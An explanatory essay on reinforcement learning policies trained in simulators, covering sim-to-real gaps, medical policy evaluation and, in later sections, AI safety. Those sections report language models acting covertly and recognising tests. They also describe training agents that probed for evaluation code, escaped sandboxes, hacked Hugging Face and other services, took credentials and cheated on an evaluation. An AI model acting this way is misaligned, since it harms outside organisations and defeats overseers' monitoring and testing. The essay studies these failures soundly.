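Engineers can also train a world model on recordings of the real system and use it as the simulator, as Wu and colleagues did with their walking robot's records. Nobody has to write down equations, which is useful where the physics is complicated, but the method assumes that the recordings cover the situations the new policy will reach. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, in which the error in a policy's estimated value has two parts. One depends on how well the network fits the recordings, and the other grows with the distance between the new policy and the policy that produced them. More training on the same recordings reduces only the first part.

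*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, and tried to rebuild such simulators from recordings. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but policies trained in them were useless.

None of the 10,000 rows in the recordings was a fall. The rebuilt simulators that used a single network predicted that the policies would fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, or about one episode. When run outside these simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Even when the auditors gave these simulators the true history up to shortly before a fall, the simulators predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases, so the problem was not only small errors accumulating over a long prediction.

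The policies' predicted states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of the original developers' policy. This was partly because the policies were trained on walking speeds and directions that the recordings didn't contain. Only 12.8% of the commands used in training were near one of the 21 recorded commands. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator stayed closer to the recordings, at 1.9 times as far away as the developers' policy, but even that simulator missed all eight of the policy's falls that the auditors checked in this way.

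The finding comes from a pilot on one type of robot, and the audit presents its diagnosis as descriptive, so the diagnosis doesn't prove which cause mattered most. Still, a network probably can't learn what falling looks like from recordings of flawless walking. The usual check, accuracy on held-out recordings, can't reveal the problem because those recordings contain no falls either.

Two common precautions are to train several networks and treat disagreement among their predictions as a warning, and to subtract reward when the policy strays from the data. The first helps only if the predictions differ where they are wrong. Networks trained only on recordings of good walking might well all wrongly predict that the robot will stay upright. Subtracting reward is safer, but it limits how much the policy can improve because it keeps the policy close to what the recordings show.

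Dann and colleagues propose to change what the simulator learns. Instead of predicting recordings as accurately as possible, it should give every policy roughly the value that the policy would have in reality:

$$\min_{\hat M}\; \max_{\pi}\; \left|V_{\pi}(M) - V_{\pi}(\hat M)\right|$$

A simulator can be improved through a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real system, and the other corrects the simulator to shrink that difference. The search for this policy can provably be treated as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward at each step is an estimate of the simulator's error at that step. This approach also saves effort on details that don't affect a policy's value. For example, a simulator that ignores the static on a television in the background predicts the picture badly but can still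 give the correct value for every policy.

In their experiments, prediction error in the regions that mattered for the task fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible performance. The validation used a controlled two-dimensional scenario, so it provides little evidence about legged robots yet. Correcting the simulator where a policy exploits it is also difficult in practice, because someone has to find out what the real system does there. For a walking robot, that means recording some falls. Wu and colleagues' robot produced such data automatically because it kept falling over as it learned.

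### Balloons and plasma

Two landmark projects trained policies in simulators that engineers had built largely from weather records and physics, then deployed the policies without further training. In the first, which Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2020, a controller steered balloons belonging to Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access from the stratosphere. Such a balloon can steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind that blows in a useful direction, so the controller repeatedly chose whether to go up, go down or hold its altitude, aiming to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station. The simulator replayed historical winds and added random variation, since weather records are too coarse to show every local current. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller kept its balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's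 previous controller.

In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma hot enough for fusion research. At the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, their policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They had trained it entirely in a simulator that solved the equations for the plasma and the coils. Without further training, it held real plasmas in several shapes, and in one experiment it held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

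To keep the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, the tokamak team also gave it low rewards and ended simulated episodes early when it entered conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. This works only for errors that the engineers already know about. Parameter randomisation, in which they varied plasma properties that they couldn't measure precisely, covered some of the rest.

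These settings could be simulated for different reasons. A single balloon has no noticeable effect on the wind, so engineers can test any policy against the same recorded wind, and there are decades of records. The plasma reacts to every action, but it follows equations that physicists have long studied. A plasma discharge at TCV also lasts only seconds, so conditions have little time to drift. Behdin and colleagues make a similar point about these and other celebrated frozen policies, arguing that their surroundings were stable or easy to simulate, or that the policy ran too briefly or in too narrow a setting for serious changes to appear.

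### A hundred cars on a highway

In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little more, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road, wasting fuel. A car that leaves a sensible gap and drives at a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. In November 2022, a consortium including the University of California, Berkeley, put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville to do this. The cars controlled only their speed, and humans steered. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the learned controllers.

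The simulator had a single lane. The lead car replayed the speeds of a real vehicle recorded on the same highway. One automated car followed it, and then 24 cars with simulated human drivers. The team used the fuel consumption of those 24 cars to measure how well the automated car had smoothed the flow. For evaluation, the team lined up eight of these 25-car groups behind the lead car, so 4% of the cars following it were automated.

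The human drivers followed a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here v is the driver's speed, v<sub>0</sub> is the driver's preferred speed on an empty road, and s is the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with how fast the driver is closing in on that car. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, and δ controls how quickly acceleration falls as speed approaches v<sub>0</sub>. With δ at 4, a driver at half the desired speed whose gap is twice as long as desired accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25, or about 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the desired length, the result is 1 − 0.06 − 1, and the driver brakes gently. Jang and colleagues chose the parameters to reproduce the way real traffic becomes unstable, and added random noise to each driver's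 acceleration to set off the waves.

Replaying a recording is reasonable here for much the same reason as with the wind. In a single lane, drivers mostly react to the car ahead, so the leader would have driven the same way whatever the automated car behind it did. This reasoning fails when cars can change lanes, because a steady driver who leaves a long gap invites others to move into it, and a one-lane recording doesn't show how often they would. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that the one-lane simulator leaves out lane changes, and adds a model of them fitted to data.

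The real cars also received crude information. A central server suggested target speeds based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes in stretches of 500 to 800 metres. A traffic wave can move a long way in three minutes, so the controller had to use a forecast as well as its own car's sensor readings.

Over five days, the 100 cars drove 22,752 miles in live traffic, which is strong evidence that a policy trained in a simple simulator can operate on a public highway. It is harder to establish how much the policy improved traffic. According to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the experiment used various control algorithms, so a change in overall traffic flow would not show how much the learned controllers contributed. Traffic also varies from day to day, and nobody can repeat the same morning without the automated cars.

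Human behaviour is harder to simulate than wind or plasma, partly because it follows no known equation. The Intelligent Driver Model is a good summary of how people follow a car, but a tired driver, a lorry driver and a driver late for work may each deviate from it differently. A model that fits drivers on average can also fit some groups much worse than others. Randomising the model's parameters produces more cautious or more aggressive drivers, but they all still follow the same formula, so none of them overtakes out of annoyance.

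People also respond to the policy itself. Drivers who often meet cars that leave long gaps may learn to cut in front of them, which would change the traffic the policy was trained for. Recordings made before the test can't show that reaction, so engineers need recordings of drivers who have met the new controller to check a simulator of how drivers react to it. They can check a wind simulator against winds that no balloon affected.

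## What inspecting a trained policy can show

Before releasing a policy, people can look for errors it picked up from its simulator. They can run it many more times in the simulator, approximate it with a simpler rule that they can read, prove that it has a certain property, estimate its results from records of real decisions, or try it in the real setting under supervision. These five methods provide different information, and all of them assume that the policy is no longer being updated.

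### Test runs in the simulator

Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 independent simulated runs without a failure. If its true failure rate per run were p, the probability of 3,000 clean runs would be (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. With 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The borderline value is

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

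Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs estimates an upper limit on the failure rate, so 3,000 clean runs put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes three million clean runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real robot. A company whose robots make 10,000 deliveries a day may need that many, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten failures a day.

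The bound holds only for the situations that the simulator generates, in the proportions in which it generates them. If a policy trained in the driving simulator without ambulances never gives way to one, and an ambulance approaches on 1 in 200 real trips, the policy fails on 0.5% of trips. That rate is five times the bound, and no number of runs in that simulator would reveal it. The bound also requires new tests after each change to the policy. If engineers fix every failure and then repeat the same 3,000 tests, they have fitted the policy to those tests and the formula no longer applies.

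Counting failures also requires someone to define failure. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) describes a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place. It may spill water on electronics along the way and still count as successful. Bharadhwaj proposes that several people watch the trained robot, mark each stretch of its behaviour as acceptable or not, and give the buyer a sheet showing the acceptable share for each task. An illustrative sheet lists 0.87 for one task and 0.52 for another, so a buyer would know to use the robot only for the first. The reviewers would notice the spilled water, which an automatic count of completed tasks would miss, but Bharadhwaj reports no experiment testing the proposal.

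### The diabetes simulator

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of certain insulin treatments. These included controllers for an artificial pancreas, a device that adjusts an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of equations, with its own parameters, for how meals, insulin and blood glucose affect one another.

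The argument for accepting virtual patients compared them with animals. A dog's metabolism differs from a person's, and a few dogs can't represent how widely human patients vary in their response to insulin. The virtual patients reproduced much of the variation that researchers had measured in people. They were plausibly better evidence than the animals of whether a controller was safe enough to try on human volunteers, and testing with them was much faster.

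The FDA's acceptance covered only that step, and developers still had to run supervised trials with people. Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good results in the simulator do not guarantee the same in patients. They saw it as a way to rule out poor controllers and test extreme situations. The first version also had gaps. For example, it kept a virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin the same all day, a flaw that later versions corrected.

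Simulated runs without failures are weaker evidence of how a controller will perform on real patients if it was trained by reinforcement learning on the same virtual patients than if it was designed by other means and first run on them in the test. Training gave the learned policy thousands of chances to exploit errors in the virtual patients' equations.

### Approximations that people can read

Test runs show what a policy does but not why. To help explain its behavior, engineers can record the policy's choices in thousands of situations and fit a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, that predicts them. The tree might show, for instance, that a cooling controller relies on the day of the month. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, recommend checking for this kind of dependence, because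 a policy that relies on a clearly irrelevant input is probably flawed.

The tree describes the network only where both choose the same action. Suppose they do so on 98% of decisions and that differences are independent. The chance that they choose the same action on all of 13 decisions is 0.98<sup>13</sup>, or about 77%, so they differ at least once in nearly a quarter of such runs. The differences are probably concentrated in unusual situations, because the data used to build the tree come mostly from common ones. Engineers can remove the problem by installing the tree instead of the network, but the tree usually performs somewhat worse.

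Sometimes people can read a policy's output directly. In the AI Economist, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues reported in 2022, simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn income. A planner sets an income tax rate for each bracket at the start of every simulated tax year. The workers and the planner are all reinforcement learning agents, so the workers learn to respond to the taxes while the planner learns to set them. In one version, the planner's reward combines total production with equality of income. In an economy simple enough to solve with tax theory, the planner's taxes matched the theoretical solution. In a more complicated economy, the planner balanced equality and production better than the tax systems it was compared with, even though some workers learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

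An economist can read such a schedule in a minute, compare it with theory and ask why the rate jumps at a particular bracket. The income-shifting is also useful to know about, since real taxpayers might do the same. These observations can justify studying a schedule further, but not adopting one, because the rates make sense only given how the simulated workers behave, which the schedule doesn't show. A high top rate may do no damage in a simulated economy where nobody can emigrate, hire an accountant or hide money abroad. Anyone who wanted to use the schedule would therefore also have to inspect the simulated workers' behaviour and compare it with evidence about real people.

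### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a defined region, including those that no test run reached. Serrano and Warren (2019), in *Introspection Learning*, did this for a small policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They described the network as a set of equations and added the condition that the craft is outside the landing zone and the policy's preferred action would take it further away. A program called a solver then searched for a state that satisfies both the equations and the condition.

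The solver may prove that no such state exists anywhere in the region. If it finds one, engineers have an example of bad behaviour, but they need to confirm it by running the network on that state, because this solver allows a small numerical error. The solver may also run out of time without an answer. Serrano and Warren put the states they found back into training as examples of failure. Over 20 training runs, the agent then solved the task after 893 attempts on average, while the ordinary version did not on average solve it within the limit of 500,000 steps.

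A proof of this kind concerns the policy's choice in one state at a time. It can establish that the policy never steers away from the landing zone, but proving that the craft never crashes would also require a model of what happens after each action, which brings back the reality gap. The solver may also find a bad state that the craft could never reach. Someone also has to write the property down in advance, which the facility managers of the cooling plant found very hard to do.

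Exact searches also become impractically slow for networks much larger than the landing policy, which had two layers of 32 units, or roughly 1,500 adjustable numbers. In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues reported wide agreement that adequate methods for verifying safety did not exist even for frozen systems.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses data that one policy produced to estimate how a different policy would perform. It is the only one of the five methods that uses real outcomes without putting anyone at new risk. In medicine, the data are records of what doctors did and whether patients survived.

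The commonest approach is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that look as if the new policy could have produced them. Let π<sub>e</sub> be the policy under evaluation and π<sub>b</sub> the doctors' policy. A record with states s<sub>t</sub>, actions a<sub>t</sub> and T steps gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight times outcome over all records. Many policies are fixed, meaning they always choose the same action in the same state. For these, the top of each fraction is 1 if the doctor did what the policy would have done and 0 if not. A single mismatch makes the product zero, so the record has no weight in the estimate.

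Suppose there are 10,000 records of 10 decisions each, and the policy matches the doctors' choice with the same probability at every step, independently. The share of usable records is that probability to the power of 10:

| Chance of a match at each step | Usable records out of 10,000 | Patients each usable record stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 5,990 | 1.7 |
| 80% | About 1,070 | 9.3 |
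| 50% | About 10 | 1,024 |

In the last row, one more death among the ten patients with usable records would raise the estimated death rate by 10 percentage points. The method is therefore most reliable for policies that hardly differ from current practice, which have the least potential to improve on it. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) calls the number of usable records the effective sample size and advises readers to look for it.

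Gottesman and colleagues had tested the method a year earlier on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. The team used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database. For the policy they trained, only 25 of 3,855 test patients were usable on average. Even for a fixed policy that always took the doctors' most common action, the number was 167. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients.

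These numbers make the estimates noisy, and the way records drop out can also bias them. In one of the team's comparisons, a policy of never treating anybody seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. Its only usable records came from patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and doctors had mostly left those patients untreated because they were not very ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors almost never do that, so the records of critical patients, and with them most of the deaths, would get almost no weight in the estimate. The study did not use off-policy evaluation for this reason. It also points out that the formula requires the probability of doctors choosing each treatment, which researchers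 have to estimate.

Before any weighting, researchers also have to condense each patient's history into a state, and leaving out information can produce misleading results. For example, if the state doesn't record how ill the patient is, treatment appears to cause deaths because the sickest patients get the most of it. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, though the data and the algorithm were the same.

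### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy for sepsis comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the policy's choices had a higher estimated value than those of human doctors. They too used MIMIC-III, from which they took 17,083 admissions. They sorted each four-hour period into one of 750 patient states and combined five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors to get 25 possible actions. They then counted how often each action led from one state to another and used the resulting table of probabilities as the simulator. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

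The team built 500 such models, chose the policy with the highest cautious estimate of value on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

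The separate database guards against choosing a policy that did well on the held-out patients by chance, but a flaw in the evaluation method would affect both databases. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that comparing doses can be a weak test of a policy. In their data, mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were closest to those of a random policy, and among patients whose doses were closest to those of a policy that treated nobody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends small doses produces this pattern. Their paper appeared a few months before the AI Clinician paper, and three of the AI Clinician's developers co-authored it, so it is not a rebuttal.

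Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) directly criticized the system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that this happened because the evaluation leaves out the hard cases. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors but hardly counted against a policy that would have done something else. They also objected to the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one period, so the record shows normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the policy may learn to associate the two.

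Jeter and colleagues then built their own version and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their policy advised no treatment. This example is the weakest part of their case because they used 5,366 patients, one-hour periods and their own model, which makes it weak evidence about the original policy.

Jeter and colleagues made a stronger argument about readability. The AI Clinician's developers had fitted a simpler model to predict when the policy would give a drug, and ranked the patient measurements by how much they helped the prediction. The ranking looked medically sensible. Jeter and colleagues replied with a hypothetical policy that copies doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many other illnesses. A ranking would correctly put other illnesses near the top, which would look sensible, but it would not show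 that the policy withdraws treatment from those patients.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered most of these points. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method scores it using only the healthiest patients. If the same bias had driven their own policy, it would mostly have recommended no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They had also limited the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommendation.

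The reply addresses one direction of bias but not the shortage of evidence. If doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time, they take it three times in a row in about 1 in 8,000 cases. Komorowski and colleagues had softened the policy so that it picked its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1%. A mismatched record therefore still counts, but with very little weight.

They also checked the simulator itself. In 2.5 million simulated patient histories, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. However, the simulated patients received the treatment that doctors usually give, so the close match is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for treatments doctors seldom chose. Similarly, the robot simulators' accuracy on flawless walking was little evidence that they were accurate on falls.

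Both sides agreed that the policy was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and said it needed prospective testing first.

### Supervised trials

In a supervised trial, the policy acts in the real setting, or advises the people who do, while someone watches and can step in. This is the only method that measures the effects of the policy's own actions. The alternate-day comparison in the cooling plant was such a trial, although that agent kept learning throughout. Hospitals can work up to one in stages, first recording the policy's recommendations without showing them to anyone, then showing them to doctors who can ignore them, and then assigning patients at random to doctors with or without the advice.

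If doctors can overrule the policy, the trial measures the doctor and the policy together. This may be more useful to know, since hospitals would probably use the policy that way, but the result depends on when doctors follow its advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, repeats an estimate that such models could cut deaths from around 13% to around 5%. It also treats as an open question whether doctors who work with such a model would do better than doctors alone.

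Researchers running a trial of this kind would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. Even then, they would probably miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

There still seems to be no published randomised evidence for a learned sepsis policy. The most prominent recent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin to the usual drug. The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. In records from more than 200 US hospitals, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had about 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences. The study's question is narrower than the AI Clinician's because it concerns only when to start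 one drug, which makes the records easier to use. But the evidence is still observational, and doctors may have had reasons for waiting that were not recorded.

Gazi and colleagues cite several health care trials from 2024 and 2025 in which reinforcement learning showed promise for personalising health support in everyday life, for example through phone messages. The algorithm in these trials keeps learning from the people it treats, so they provide evidence about learning in deployment. They don't show whether a policy that learned from records and then stopped changing can safely choose drug doses.

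### Agents that recognise a test

All of these methods except formal proof judge a policy by what it does while people examine it. A capable agent might notice the examination and behave better. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of simulated runs as tests and never fails in those. Of 3,000 runs without a failure, only about 300 then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. If it recognises every run as a test, the runs provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

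The evidence for this comes from language models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the evaluation company Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether extra training could stop OpenAI's models from acting covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from the people they work for. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that the more aware the models were, the less often they acted covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at recognizing tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

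*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using transcripts of both. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 says that models that can make this distinction have become more common, and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

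How much this matters depends on the policy. A balloon controller that receives only winds and its own position has no concept of being tested, but it may still respond to accidental differences between simulated and real readings, such as the lack of sensor noise in simulation. Engineers can check for such differences by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of reading apart. If a good classifier fails, the policy probably can't tell them apart either.

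Testers of language-model agents can make the tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real use, or try to suppress the internal signals that accompany awareness of a test. Neither method guarantees that the agent has no remaining clue that it is being tested. A formal proof would avoid this problem, because the solver works from the network's equations rather than its behaviour in tests, but these networks are far too large for that. The objection is therefore serious for language-model agents, and people who release one have reason to keep monitoring it in use even after it passes every test.

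### Who gets to inspect

Whittlestone and colleagues worry that private training leaves the public with fewer warning signs, and this concern applies to all five methods. A developer can run 3,000 tests, publish the ones that found no problems and not disclose that an earlier version failed.

Public warning signs from deployment are often accidents, and a simulated accident can arguably teach the same thing with less harm. But it doesn't help the public if nobody outside the company hears about it.

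Outside researchers disputed the AI Clinician's evaluation, states and readability within months of publication, before it had been used to treat any patients. They could do so because the article described the method in detail and the main database was open to researchers. But Jeter and colleagues asked for the code in October 2018 and wrote in February 2019 that they still didn't have it, so they built their own version. Komorowski and colleagues answered that they had put the code on a public website in January and sent the link to everyone who had asked. They could not share the patient data because the organisations that hold it control access.

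A developer can therefore train a policy privately and still allow public inspection by releasing the policy, the simulator and the failed tests, or by giving independent examiners access to them. Companies have commercial reasons not to do this. Whittlestone and colleagues conclude that if policies transferred better from simulation to the real world, it would be important to work out how outsiders can assess and oversee high-risk uses.

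## Training environments connected to real computers

Training in a simulator protects outsiders only if nothing the agent does there affects them. If z is the state of everything outside the simulator and a is the agent's action, the condition is

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

The condition is that the agent's choice of action makes no difference to what happens outside the training environment. The IBM cooling agent met it because nothing connected EnergyPlus to a real chiller.

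Software agents are harder to separate from the world. Such an agent is usually a language model that reads files, runs programs and searches the web to complete a task. It learns in a sandbox, a set of real computers cut off from outside systems. When it deletes a file, the operating system really deletes it. A mistaken deletion is harmless as long as the file is a copy and the machine can't reach anything important. Engineers can reset the sandbox afterwards, but they can't take back a message that has already left it.

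Even rare failures of isolation matter, because reinforcement learning needs many runs. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 100,000 runs is about 10%. Training can also make escapes more likely. If something outside the environment helps the agent earn reward, each update makes the actions that led there more likely, just as training reinforced box surfing in the hide-and-seek game. If the chance per run rose to one in 10,000, the same 100,000 runs would produce about ten escapes on average.

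### Why developers build realistic sandboxes

Developers accept this risk largely because of the reality gap. A simulated chiller only approximates a real one, but a simulated software office can run the same programs as a real office. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used this advantage to train a language model for software engineering. (Cursor also trains on the reactions of live users, which is direct use.)

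Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness that its deployed product uses. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Each training environment is a separate virtual machine with a full set of development tools, including a browser. The product depends on Cursor's servers for some features, such as searching a codebase by meaning, so the company runs a second copy of those servers for training. The training setup deliberately differs from the product in a few ways, such as checking the model's tool commands more strictly.

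Ordinary benchmark tasks would have been a poor substitute. In Cursor's own test set, which comes from its engineers' real sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long and the median change is 181 lines of code. In two public benchmarks, the median description is 1,185 to 3,055 characters long and the median change is 7 to 10 lines. A model trained on tasks like the public ones would get little practice at interpreting vague requests.

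Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's test set, compared with 36.0% for the model it started from. Its gains on two public benchmarks were smaller, at 8.6 and 14.4 percentage points. These results are consistent with realistic training helping most on realistic tasks, but they don't prove it, because Composer 2 also received extra training on code before reinforcement learning, and Cursor designed the test on which it improved most.

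The training machines are only partly isolated, by design. The agent can search the web, and all internet traffic from a training machine passes through a service that can refuse requests and remove sensitive information. Cursor says the purpose is "to limit any external impact", which is a weaker goal than preventing it. Each real tool or website makes the training more realistic but also gives the agent another possible way to affect outsiders.

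### Escapes during training at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of their sandboxes had no permitted access to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service on 12 May, and that an agent reached the internet two weeks later. By early July, according to the report, the agents were using the shared service so heavily that it stopped working.

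An OpenAI team had seen both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how much the agents were communicating. They had the service repaired, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

OpenAI later searched its training records for the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code and shared data with one another without permission. The company found that training had reinforced the probing, and thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things later. The evidence comes from a developer studying its own model after the fact, and rising rates alone don't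 establish a cause, but they are consistent with the concern that training can make escape more likely.

### The July intrusion during evaluation

The best-known incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve an answer. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than its released products have because it wanted to measure its models' full abilities.

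From 8 July, the agents had internet access again and began looking for solutions on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they broke into four other services. The agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI discovered all this through a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

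Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier training runs therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An impossible task in a physics simulator wastes computing time, but an agent that rarely gives up may respond to one in a sandbox by trying until it reaches something outside it.

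Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because some had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent found its answer, and had told the others. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

The July intrusion also exposes a weakness in indirect use. People usually examine a policy before its actions affect anyone, but in this case the examination itself did the damage. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a related problem at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access to make a cybersecurity evaluation realistic, so they didn't have to escape to reach outside systems. In a small number of runs, they took action against real people and systems that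 went beyond their task.

### The pauses and the September incident

In response to the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that preliminary evidence about the cybersecurity abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra, also contributed to the decision. OpenAI expanded automated monitoring of what its agents do. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. In July, eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers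 and the security alert.

On 20 September, an agent got out again, this time during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. The known effects were much smaller than in July, but the incident came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes. It also shows how easily simulated and real data can mix. If a training algorithm had updated the model on the chatbot's replies, that would have been direct use of real data.

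OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. The AI Security Institute, which had paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after its own incident, restarted most of its evaluation work at about the same time, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Anthropic, whose models had also acted against outside organisations, has begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

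### Safety cases for training runs

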